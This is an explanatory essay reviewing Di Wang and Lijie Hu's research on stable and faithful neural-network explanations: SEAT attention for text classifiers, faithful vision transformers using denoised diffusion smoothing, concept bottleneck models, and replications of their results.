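# Di Wang and Lijie Hu on Stable and Faithful Explanations: SEAT, Faithful Vision Transformers and Concept Bottleneck Models

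## Why an explanation should be stable as well as faithful

Di Wang and Lijie Hu are computer scientists who study explanations of neural networks, meaning ways to show a person which parts of an input, or which intermediate judgements, produced a model's output. Wang studied mathematics in China and Canada, received a doctorate in computer science from the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2020, and has been an assistant professor at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia since early 2021. He leads the Provable Responsible AI and Data Analytics (PRADA) Lab there, which also works on privacy and fairness. On his KAUST profile page, *Di Wang*, he says he aims to develop "provable and practical algorithms" for problems of trust in machine learning, which in practice means methods with a mathematical guarantee. Hu wrote her doctorate under Wang, finished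 it in 2025, and is now an assistant professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. In her research statement, *Towards Usable and Useful Explainable AI*, she asks whether people can trust the explainers themselves, and lists stability first among the properties she has tried to improve. Hu is the first author and Wang the senior author of their main joint papers, and they share the views in them with their co-authors.

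### Heat maps and concepts

Suppose a vision transformer (ViT), a common kind of image model, has to name the species of a bird in a photograph. It cuts the photograph into patches and computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch counts in the rest of the calculation. Software can draw these weights over the photograph as a heat map. If the bright patches are on the wing, a viewer will conclude that the model based its answer on the wing.

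Text classifiers can be read the same way, with words in place of patches. In a simple one, an encoder turns the word at position t into a vector h_t. A scoring function rates each position, and the model converts the ratings into positive weights w_t that add up to one. It then predicts the label from the weighted sum w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + …. The weights look like an explanation because a vector with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the sum. But many encoders mix information from neighbouring words into each h_t, so a high weight at one position doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction depended on the word there.

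For the bird, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) would instead first predict concepts that people have names for, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predict the species from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wrote this design as f(g(x)), where the concept predictor g maps the image x to concept values and the label predictor f maps those values to a label. They tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as the concepts. One can train f and g separately, train f on the outputs of a finished g, or train both together with a setting that trades concept accuracy against label accuracy. Joint training gave the wrong species for 19.9% of test photographs and the other two schemes for about 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network trained without concepts. The jointly trained model got about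 3% of the attributes wrong.

Accuracy falls slightly, but a person can correct the model. If it has marked a bird's wings as brown and a birder can see that they are black, she changes the concept values and f computes a new answer. Koh and colleagues caution that such an edit shows how the prediction depends on the concept value inside the model and does not establish what causes what in the world. The edit also means little if the predicted concepts do not match the real ones.

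### Faithfulness, and the dispute over attention

A heat map or a list of concepts can look convincing and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, believes a plausible explanation of it, and acts on reasons the model did not use. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help because the correct answers would come with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would not reflect how the model made its predictions.

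Researchers can't compare an explanation directly with a model's true reasoning, so they test faithfulness indirectly. Some erase the words that a heat map ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Others rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test is much better at disproving faithfulness than proving it, because a single counterexample disproves it, while a proof might have to cover every possible input. They would rather researchers measure degrees of faithfulness than classify methods as faithful or unfaithful.

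Attention became the main test case. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took trained text models and searched for different attention weights that did not change the output. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste". The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead, but the score stayed at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), so the two sets of weights cannot both identify the one word responsible. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006.

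Jain and Wallace also compared attention with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much a small change in the word changes the output. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37, where 1 would be full agreement. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that encodes each word on its own, which fits their suspicion that the encoder's mixing of information between words lowers the correlation. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes in which a few words are enough to identify diabetes. For patients with that diagnosis, moving the attention did change the output.

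Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had swapped the attention weights from outside the model, one text at a time, with the rest of the model frozen. A trained component normally computes these weights, so they argued that an alternative should count only if some trained model would produce it. They added that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that a second set of workable weights does not make the first set false.

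Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained such rivals, models that had to match the original's predictions across a whole dataset while making their attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, one rival with very different weights scored 0.905 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.902 for the original. But when they gave the rival's weights to a simple model that processes each word in isolation, that model scored only 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights. The rival's weights had lost much of the original's information about which words matter. The same thing happened on two of the other three datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter still conceded that the rivals should concern anyone who wants attention to provide a single true explanation.

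Later work has made some progress on this question but has not settled it. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. After the subtraction, any two sets of weights that lead to the same internal result are identical. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. The paper cautions that attention shows where information is routed but does not directly show what the model uses.

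### From stability to faithfulness

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and checked whether the output changed. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a stable replacement for attention in text classifiers, instead examines how the weights respond to changes in the input or the training run. Its opening example is the sentence "This film is just plain horrible", which an ordinary classifier rates as negative with 99.9% confidence. Replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" makes the classifier rate the sentence as positive, with 59.2% confidence, and also shifts the heat map.

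They argue from cases like this that an unstable heat map cannot be faithful, so a faithful explanation has to be stable. Attention weights shift with trivial changes, such as a synonym, a little noise in the numbers that represent a word, or a different random seed for training. None of these gives the model a new reason for its label. Part of any heat map therefore reflects noise, and a user who sees a single map cannot tell which part. Someone can also alter the map dramatically by adding a small, well-chosen disturbance to the input, which makes it useless for diagnosing the model.

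The evidence for the first step is less consistent than it sounds. For the effect of random seeds, Hu and colleagues cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained eight models from different seeds. The attention weights varied widely on hospital notes of patients without diabetes, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found them "surprisingly robust" on short sentences from film reviews. The "horrible" example is also an odd choice of evidence, because the verdict changed from negative to positive along with the heat map. The model had presumably processed the sentence differently, and an unchanged heat map would have hidden this.

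*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to images and splits faithfulness into completeness and stability. Completeness means that the explanation covers every factor relevant to the prediction. If the model used both a bird's wing and its beak, for example, the map must mark both. Stability means that the explanation changes little under slight perturbations and agrees with human understanding.

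Both halves of this definition of faithfulness have a weakness. Hu and colleagues state, without testing it, that attention in ViTs already has completeness. Jain and Wallace's results give reason to doubt this, although their experiments were on text. The other half, agreement with human understanding, is plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep separate from faithfulness. If a model identifies a bird's species from the branch behind it, a map that highlights the bird is easy to understand but unfaithful.

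The prediction assumption supports a narrower claim, that stability is necessary for faithfulness, at least where the model's decisions are themselves steady. If the input and output barely change but the heat map changes a lot, that counts against the method that produced it. This doesn't show that stability is sufficient for faithfulness, or even close to sufficient.

### A map that never moves

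Suppose a program draws the same heat map over every photograph, always brightest in the middle. No perturbation can change the map, so it is perfectly stable, but it carries no information about the model being explained.

This is more plausible than it seems. Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the attention in their classifiers so that every word received equal weight. On news articles, the frozen version scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. Its heat map was blank, so other parts of the network must have sorted the articles.

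The definitions differ in how well they exclude constant maps. A SEAT must share most of its top-ranked words with vanilla attention, the ordinary attention of the unmodified model, and its predictions must stay close to that model's and resist noise. *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2024, with Wang as senior author) applies the same requirement to concepts, so the highest-weighted ones must overlap with those of the original CBM. A constant map fails these tests unless the original was constant too. The drawback is that the new explanation inherits the original's errors, so if vanilla attention gives high weight to the wrong words, a more stable version of it will too.

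The vision paper's definition has no such requirement. It requires only that a ViT's top-ranked patches and its prediction stay nearly fixed when the image changes slightly. A ViT that applied the same unequal attention weights to every image and gave every image the same label would be useless, but it would count as faithful under this definition alone. The paper's method starts from an ordinary trained ViT and is not meant to produce such a model.

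### When the model's own reasoning moves

Now suppose the photograph lies close to the line between two species. The model classifies it as a crow because of the wing, but after a few pixels are darkened, it classifies it as a blackbird because of the beak. A faithful explanation has to change from the wing to the beak too, so keeping it the same would make it false. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption, dissimilar decisions should also get dissimilar explanations.

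As part of their reply, Hu and colleagues require stable predictions along with stable maps. They illustrate the need with the vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2), which rank their entries in the same order but differ so much in size that a model could predict different labels from them. This requirement prevents the model from switching from crow to blackbird within the protected distance of the photograph, so the awkward case does not arise there.

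That is a fair answer, but it changes the model into one that a steady map can describe. It does not explain why the original classifier wavered between crow and blackbird. A model might also give the same label for different reasons, answering "crow" because of the wing before the change and because of the beak after it. Only the prediction assumption rules this out, and Jacovi and Goldberg present it as something researchers rely on, leaving whether it is true for later discussion.

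The vision paper also says that an explanation should change when important features are heavily perturbed but stay stable under small perturbations. Lai and colleagues call the first property sensitivity and want a concept to respond when crucial features are missing. Yet none of the four conditions in their formal definition requires sensitivity, since two require similarity to the original model and the others require resistance to perturbation. The hope is that overlap with the original model's top concepts will also produce sensitivity.

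Another difficulty is that a small change to an image can be an important one. The definitions require the explanation to stay stable under every change within a fixed distance, whatever that change does to the image. A pale ring around the eye may be all that distinguishes two bird species, and removing it may count as a small change by that measure.

The vision paper's impact statement also connects this work to AI alignment. Hu and colleagues note that ViTs are a major component of large vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together. They say their technique could make such systems harder to manipulate and so contribute to the "superalignment of emergent superintelligences". Superalignment is the problem of keeping AI systems far more capable than people in line with human intentions. The paper's experiments cover image classification and segmentation (marking which pixels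 belong to which object), but do not involve vision-language models or test whether a system acts as its developers intend.

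## SEAT, a stable replacement for attention in text models

Hu and colleagues also swapped the two synonyms into the "horrible" sentence for a classifier that uses Stable and Explainable Attention (SEAT). The ordinary classifier had switched its prediction to positive, but the SEAT classifier only went from 99.9% to 98.9% negative.

To see how far the heat maps moved, they compare two sets of attention weights, a and b, by their Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far each set lies from the average of the two, m:

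JSD(a, b) = ½ Σ a_t log(a_t / m_t) + ½ Σ b_t log(b_t / m_t)

The result is zero for identical weights and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69. The swap changed the vanilla map by 0.012, less than 2% of the maximum, and the SEAT map by less than a ten-millionth. A third classifier, trained on disturbed words, stayed at 99.9% negative although its map changed by 0.014. A model's prediction can therefore be steadier than its heat map, and SEAT's definition covers only the prediction.

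### Three conditions

Wang (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Transformers*, describes the goal as a substitute for attention that is more stable but keeps its most important characteristics for explanation and prediction. SEAT turns this goal into three conditions. Write w(x) for the vanilla weights on a text x, w̃(x) for the SEAT weights, and y(x, w) for the probabilities that the model predicts when it uses the weights w. For every text, a SEAT must satisfy:

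- Closeness of prediction: D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) ≤ γ
- Similarity of explainability: V_k(w̃(x), w(x)) ≥ β
- Stability: D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ)) ≤ α for every shift δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

D₁ and D₂ measure how much two predictions differ. V_k is the top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-ranked words that the two sets of weights share. The shift δ is a change to the attention weights themselves, and R is its maximum allowed size. Ideally γ and α are close to 0, β is close to 1 and R is large.

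Hu and colleagues write that γ = 0 would make the two sets of weights identical. But Jain and Wallace found very different weights that gave the same output, which suggests that it wouldn't. This is a good reason to have the overlap condition as well.

The authors justify the stability condition indirectly, by treating a new random seed, a synonym, or noise in an embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) as a shift δ in the attention weights. They reason that if the prediction tolerates every small shift, it will tolerate all of these too. But a synonym also changes the word vectors h_t that the weights multiply, and the condition assumes that the text and its vectors stay fixed.

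The condition also does not limit how much the heat map can change. In the abstract of the conference version, Hu and colleagues say that slight perturbations will not change "the attention and prediction distribution too much", but the formula bounds only the change in the prediction.

The authors describe R = ∞ with α = 0 as the condition's ideal case. Any attention weights would then produce the same prediction, so a heat map drawn from them would explain nothing. This is an extreme version of Jain and Wallace's complaint. In practice R is tiny. An example command in *SEATv2*, kaustpradalab's code for the method, sets the search radius to 0.001, while the average attention weight in a 19-word sentence is about 0.05.

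The prediction formula also shows that a SEAT can meet the condition by making the prediction more confident. The model computes a score θ · (w̃_1h_1 + w̃_2h_2 + …), where θ stands for trained parameters, and converts the score into a probability. A shift δ in the weights changes the score by θ · (δ_1h_1 + δ_2h_2 + …), which doesn't depend on w̃. The definition assumes the rest of the model stays fixed, so no choice of weights can make that change smaller. The weights can only push the prediction towards 0% or 100%, where the same change in score moves the probability less.

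### Training a SEAT

To find such weights, Hu and colleagues combine the conditions into one quantity and minimise its average over the training texts:

D₁(y(x, w̃), y(x, w)) + λ₂ L_Topk(w, w̃) + λ₁ max D₂(y(x, w̃), y(x, w̃ + δ))

The maximum runs over all shifts no larger than R. The stability and overlap terms have weights λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 1000. D₁ and D₂ are both binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for mismatched probabilities.

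In each training step, the algorithm first looks for the most harmful shift, δ, by projected gradient descent. It computes the direction in which D₂ grows fastest, moves δ a little that way, and pulls δ back to the nearest permitted point if it exceeds R. After several such moves, it holds δ fixed and adjusts the model to reduce the whole sum. As printed, the search averages over a batch of texts, so it finds a shift that is harmful across the batch but may not be the worst one for each text. The printed algorithm also subtracts the overlap and stability terms where the formula adds them. This is presumably a misprint, since it would train the model to be less stable and less like vanilla attention.

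The overlap itself can't guide this kind of training. It stays constant while the weights change slightly and then jumps when two words trade places, so it gives the algorithm no direction to move in. The authors replace it with a loss that compares the weights on the top-ranked words of each set:

L_Topk(w, w̃) = (1/2k) (Σ |w_i − w̃_i| over the top k of w + Σ |w̃_i − w_i| over the top k of w̃)

Suppose a five-word sentence has vanilla attention weights (0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, 0.08) and SEAT weights (0.35, 0.10, 0.28, 0.15, 0.12), with k = 2. Vanilla attention ranks the first and second words highest, and SEAT ranks the first and third highest, so the top-two overlap is 1/2. The absolute differences between the two sets of weights sum to 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 over vanilla attention's top two words and 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.18 over SEAT's. Adding these sums and dividing by 2k = 4 gives a loss of 0.095.

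Multiplied by λ₂ = 1000, that loss adds 95 to the total, whereas the cross-entropy of a coin-toss prediction is 0.69. At first, training will therefore mostly pull the SEAT weights towards the vanilla weights. The substitute is also stricter than the overlap, since two sets of weights can rank the same words highest and still incur a loss if their values differ. It still achieves its purpose, as the true overlap with k = 7 reached 93% on two film-review datasets, whose sentences average 19 and 23 words. Picking seven words at random from 19 would give an overlap of about 37%.

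### Steadier predictions and steadier maps

Hu and colleagues tested SEAT with three encoders. An RNN reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, a BiLSTM does this in both directions, and BERT is a larger model, a transformer already trained on general text. They used four datasets, each with two labels: film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and from Rotten Tomatoes, hate speech, and emotion recognition. They compared SEAT with vanilla attention and with five methods that disturb either the word embeddings or the attention weights during training.

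SEAT hardly reduced accuracy. On SST, F1 went from 0.811 to 0.813 with the RNN and from 0.912 to 0.907 with BERT. Across the twelve combinations of encoder and dataset, SEAT scored higher than vanilla attention in seven, the same in one and lower in four, by at most 0.008. All the F1 scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the authors used the test set to decide when to stop training. They also use F1 to check that SEAT's predictions stay close to the vanilla model's, but it can't really show this because it compares each model's predictions with the correct labels. On hate speech with BERT, F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.545, so SEAT must have disagreed with the vanilla model on a fair number of texts.

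To test stability, they added random noise to one word's embedding and compared the attention weights and predictions before and after. They measured the change in predictions by total variation distance (TVD), which they define as half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. By that definition TVD can't exceed 1, but the reported values go as high as 28.

The appendix repeats the formula without explaining the values. In one of its examples, noise flips the "horrible" sentence from 99.9% negative to 99.9% positive, which should give a TVD of 0.998, but the printed value is 2.321. In the synonym example, the vanilla model's TVD should be 0.591, but the printed value is 0.230. No single change of scale can explain both errors, so the TVD figures show at best the direction of a difference, not its size.

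The authors also trained models with only some of the terms in the objective. These are the results on SST with noise of size 0.01:

| Encoder | Terms added to closeness of prediction | JSD | TVD, as printed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | none (vanilla) | 0.025 | 21.464 | 0.814 |
| RNN | stability | 0.017 | 1.966 | 0.804 |
| RNN | overlap | 0.00000008 | 2.997 | 0.782 |
| RNN | both (SEAT) | 0.00000007 | 1.275 | 0.813 |
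| BERT | none (vanilla) | 0.140 | 2.617 | 0.912 |
| BERT | stability | 0.114 | 0.056 | 0.909 |
| BERT | overlap | 0.006 | 0.157 | 0.907 |
| BERT | both (SEAT) | 0.0000002 | 0.028 | 0.909 |

As its formula suggests, the stability term made the predictions much steadier but the heat maps only slightly steadier. Most of the maps' stability came from the overlap term, which is strange because that term trains SEAT to copy vanilla attention, whose map is unstable. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in JSD to SEAT inheriting the explainability of vanilla attention, but that doesn't explain how SEAT's map can be thousands of times steadier than the one it copies.

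JSD values this close to zero need some caution. A few in the appendix are slightly negative, which is impossible for this measure, so they are at the level of rounding error. For the BiLSTM on SST, SEAT's JSD is 0.028 in one table and 0.00000016 in another at the same noise level. A map that ignored the text would also score zero, although the 93% overlap with vanilla attention is evidence against that explanation.

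Vanilla attention was not especially unstable. With the RNN and noise of size 0.001, it changed less than the other five comparison methods on three of the four datasets.

The synonym test is the closest to what a user cares about, but its results are doubtful. The authors used BERT to replace one, two or three words with close synonyms. For SEAT and the five disturbance-trained methods, every JSD and TVD value is the same however many words were replaced. The values also match, to the last printed digit, those from the embedding test with noise of size 0.05. Only the vanilla results differ. A match across 48 numbers can hardly be a coincidence, and most likely someone copied the embedding results into the wrong tables. If so, the film sentence is the main evidence that SEAT withstands synonyms.

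### Different seeds, different models

Hu and colleagues also want attention to stay the same when training starts from a different random seed. They trained several RNNs from different seeds, took one as the base, and recorded for each test text the largest JSD between the base model's attention weights and those of the other models. They tested only vanilla attention and SEAT this way, and they reported the results in plots without giving numbers. SEAT's divergences are smaller and less spread out than vanilla attention's on SST, hate speech and Rotten Tomatoes.

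It isn't clear that this makes SEAT more faithful. Adding noise to an embedding doesn't change the model, but training with a new seed produces a different one. Suppose one classifier has learned to rely on "horrible" and another on "plain". Both classify the sentence as negative, but faithful heat maps for the two should differ, so a method that gives both the same map must be wrong about at least one of them.

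Agreement across seeds could be desirable for a purpose other than faithfulness to the model. Someone who wants to know which words signal a bad review in general, whatever the model, would prefer an answer that doesn't depend on the seed.

The test also has a practical problem. Every SEAT is trained to resemble a set of vanilla weights, but the authors do not say whether each seed had its own vanilla model. If all the SEATs copied the same one, their maps would agree for that reason alone.

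### Do the highlighted words matter?

The best evidence for SEAT's faithfulness comes from tests that erase or disturb words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after the words with the highest attention are removed, so a large drop suggests that those words mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only those words, so a small drop is better. Hu and colleagues report that SEAT had the best score, or tied for the best, on both measures for every encoder and dataset.

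With the RNN on SST, comprehensiveness rose only from 5.744 to 6.016. These values are also too large to be differences between probabilities, and again there is no explanation. With BERT on SST, comprehensiveness rose from 0.003 to 0.497, and sufficiency improved from 0.310 to zero. So without SEAT, removing the words that BERT's attention ranked highest barely changed the prediction.

That result is striking, but it raises a problem for the overlap condition, which takes vanilla attention as the standard. On this evidence, BERT's vanilla attention was a poor guide to the words that mattered, yet SEAT had to rank mostly the same words highest. If the overlap for BERT was anywhere near 93%, the improvement can't have come mainly from highlighting better words. More likely, the SEAT model depends more heavily on the words that vanilla attention already highlighted. SEAT's map may well be faithful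 to the SEAT model, but it would be a mistake to use it to explain the original BERT classifier, which apparently made its predictions in some other way.

The third measure, sensitivity, is the size of the smallest disturbance to the highlighted words that changes the predicted label. Lower is better, because a small change to words that matter should be enough to flip the label. SEAT again had the best or equal-best scores, for example 0.076 against 0.090 for vanilla attention with the RNN on SST. These scores support the claim that the highlighted words matter, but they weaken the claim that SEAT's prediction is stable, because a smaller disturbance to the right words can flip it. The stability tests used random noise in one word, which is a much milder challenge than a disturbance chosen to do harm.

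No theorem guarantees that a SEAT heat map will be stable, so the evidence for its stability comes from these experiments. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin (2025) proposes an algorithm that certifies stability for any method that scores the parts of an input, and tests it on vision and language tasks.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address the gap in the definition more directly in *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms*, the journal version of the SEAT paper. They keep the three original conditions, the third of which still bounds only the prediction, and add a second definition, SEAT++, which aims to make the interpretation itself more stable under perturbation. They tested both versions with the same three encoders and report more stability than the comparison methods, with almost no loss of accuracy.

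## Faithful vision transformers and the attempt to replicate them

In their 2024 paper on images, Hu and colleagues define a faithful vision transformer (FViT) by what must stay the same when someone slightly alters a picture. They prove that an ordinary ViT meets this definition if all its input pictures have had enough random noise added and then removed.

### What has to stay the same

Let x be an image and x′ any altered version within a distance R of it. Write f(x) for the attention weights and ȳ(x) for the class probabilities that the model predicts from them. A ViT counts as faithful if every such x′ satisfies:

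- Top-k robustness: V_k(f(x′), f(x)) ≥ β
- Prediction robustness: D(ȳ(x), ȳ(x′)) ≤ γ

V_k is the top-k overlap from SEAT, applied to patches. With k = 10 and β = 0.8, at least eight of the ten highest-ranked patches must stay in the top ten. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

The definition needs both conditions, because the predicted label can change while the attention weights keep their order, and the heat map can change while the prediction stays the same. It therefore requires more than SEAT's original stability condition.

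### Adding noise and removing it

The method, Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS), has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, meaning a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ for every colour value. The default σ is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
2. Find the matching timestep of a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise in stages. At timestep t, such a model expects the image multiplied by √a_t, plus noise of variance 1 − a_t, where a_t is a known constant. The match is the timestep at which σ² = (1 − a_t)/a_t, and DDS multiplies the noisy image by √a_t to fit.
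3. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image.
4. Run the ViT on that estimate and record its attention and its prediction.

DDS repeats this with fresh noise and combines the results. Classifying many noisy copies of an input is called randomized smoothing, and researchers had already used it to protect predictions from attack. Hu and colleagues extend it to attention and use the denoiser because noise alone can distort the heat map.

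The number of denoising steps they report doesn't fit the formula. For noise of 8/255 they give 45 steps, but with their noise schedule the formula gives 6 or 7, or about 16 if the colour values run from −1 to 1. Too many steps could smooth away more detail than necessary, but they would not weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the noise added at the start.

### Why noise gives a guarantee

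Suppose someone darkens a few pixels in the photograph of the crow. An ordinary ViT can react to those pixels. DDS adds random noise to the photograph before passing it to the denoiser and then the ViT. If the noise is large compared with the alteration, the noisy versions of the original and altered photographs have almost the same distribution, and the same noisy image could easily have come from either. Later processing cannot recover a difference that the noise has hidden, so the outputs for the two photographs must also have similar distributions.

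Hu and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by the Rényi divergence:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ Q(i) · (P(i)/Q(i))^α

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and the setting α, which must exceed 1, determines how heavily large ratios count. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are at most R apart, the divergence is at most αR²/(2σ²), and the denoiser and the ViT cannot increase it. The prediction condition therefore holds whenever

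σ² ≥ αR²/(2γ)

The same bound applies to the heat map, because the attention weights, averaged over the noise, add up to one and so also form a distribution. One can calculate the smallest divergence that would push too many patches out of the top k. If αR²/(2σ²) is below that value, no permitted change to the image can push that many out. This is easier to guarantee when the patches just inside the top k have clearly larger weights than those just outside.

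A small divergence also fixes the label. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest classes, the paper's theorem says that the top class cannot change as long as

γ ≤ −log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2(½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)))

### A very small protected region

Hu and colleagues give no numerical example, but their formulas make one easy to work out. Suppose the model gives "crow" a probability of 0.7 and "blackbird" 0.2, and take α = 2. The limit on γ is then −log(0.1 + 0.622), or about 0.325. With σ = 8/255, the guaranteed radius for the label is R = σ√(2γ/α), or about 4.6/255. Searching for a better α barely changes the radius.

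That radius is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance over all colour values. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 of these values, and the guarantee would cover an attacker who changed about 20 of them by one step each.

The attacks in the experiments use the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each value but lets the attacker change all of them. Changing all 150,528 values by the same amount produces an ℓ2 distance √150,528, or about 388, times that amount. The guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is therefore about 0.012/255, far less than the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The default attack changes values by up to 8/255, about 680 times that radius. For the theorem to guarantee the label against this attack in this example, σ would have to be about 21 times the range from black to white. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any robustness that the experiments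 show against these attacks.

The paper's own ℓ∞ radius is even smaller, because its text and algorithm divide the ℓ2 radius by the number of values, while the theorem only requires dividing by the square root of that number. A different kind of noise would not help much either, because Hu and colleagues show that Gaussian noise is close to optimal for this type of guarantee.

The experiments also differ from the guarantee in two details. The algorithm that computes the radius treats the observed label frequencies as the true probabilities, with no allowance for sampling error. The theorem's argument applies to attention averaged over the noise, while the experiments drop the lowest 10% of each heat map and then take the maximum at each point.

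### The original results

Hu and colleagues tested DDS on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and two other datasets. They used the original ViT and two variants, DeiT and Swin. For the attack, they altered each image by projected gradient descent, the same kind of search that SEAT uses in training. They drew their heat maps with Transformer Attribution, which combines attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes inside the network.

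They scored each heat map against an outline of the object. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two agree. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the area the two share by the area they cover together, and averages the result over object and background. For the ViT under attack, DDS raised pixel accuracy from 0.73 to 0.76 and mIoU from 0.62 to 0.65.

These scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness, because a faithful heat map would score badly if the ViT relied on the background. None of the paper's tables includes the top-k overlap before and after an attack, although the definition depends on it.

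A more direct test of faithfulness erases pixels, much as the SEAT tests erased words. If the explanation is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are erased first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are erased first. Under attack, average accuracy for highest-first erasure was 15.3 with DDS and 38.1 without it. For lowest-first erasure it was 63.2 with DDS and 48.6 without it, so both differences favour DDS. Some caution is still necessary, because Wu (2024) reports in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* that it is hard to distinguish advanced explanation methods from random scores using existing metrics.

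Hu and colleagues removed parts of DDS to see how much each contributed. Classification accuracy under attack was 99.5% with the full method, 98.2% without the added noise, 96.4% without the denoiser and 92.1% without either.

This last figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the main comparison, the plain ViT's accuracy under attack ranges from 78% to 82% depending on the heat-map method, even though drawing a heat map cannot change the predicted label. A third table reports zero accuracy for a plain model at the same attack strength, 8/255. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/47, so it probably covers only 47 images. The full method classified 39 correctly, the denoiser alone 38 and the noise alone none, which suggests that the denoiser provides almost all of the practical protection.

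Without an attack, adding a little noise (σ = 2/255) raised the ViT's accuracy from 85.2% to 86.4%, but adding more (σ = 10/255) lowered it to 79.6%. Under a stronger attack of 10/255, DDS no longer had the best result in every comparison. With DeiT on ImageNet, its pixel accuracy was 0.48, while another heat-map method reached 0.55 without DDS.

Hu and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier just outside the guaranteed radius R. Their attacks changed the label 23% of the time at 1.5R and 64% at 2R, which they take as evidence that the bound is tight. They tested only labels, so the results don't show whether the bound is tight for heat maps.

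It also conflicts with the other attack results. If the test used noise close to the default, 2R is tiny, about 9/255 in the crow example. Yet the model supposedly kept 83% accuracy against attacks hundreds of times larger. This may be because those attacks targeted only the plain ViT and not the whole system of noise, denoiser and ViT, which would have made them much weaker.

### The replication

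Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), four researchers at the University of Amsterdam, repeated the ImageNet experiments in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*. They used 4,276 images with outlines, the default attack and the default noise, and combined two noisy copies of each image. They also applied DDS to other heat-map methods, including Attribution Rollout, which the original paper had not tested. Some of their results under attack were:

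| Model | Heat-map method | Pixel accuracy without DDS | With DDS | mIoU without DDS | With DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Raw attention | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ViT | Rollout | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| ViT | Transformer Attribution | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| ViT | Attribution Rollout | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeiT | Raw attention | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| DeiT | Rollout | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
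| DeiT | Transformer Attribution | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| DeiT | Attribution Rollout | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The main result holds. Without an attack, Transformer Attribution on the ViT scored 0.80 for pixel accuracy and 0.62 for mIoU, so DDS recovered about 60% of the performance lost to the attack. In erasure tests on 4,000 images, the methods also ranked in the same order as in the original paper. A separate team, Changlani, Hucko and colleagues (2025), reported "certain challenges" in *Reproducibility Study of "Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers"* but also found that the main claims hold.

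The replication gave less support to the claim that DDS can improve any heat-map method, since raw attention on DeiT became clearly worse. Kurek and colleagues suggest that the methods that improved little or not at all are those that don't use gradients. But Rollout doesn't use gradients either, and on the ViT it improved as much as Transformer Attribution.

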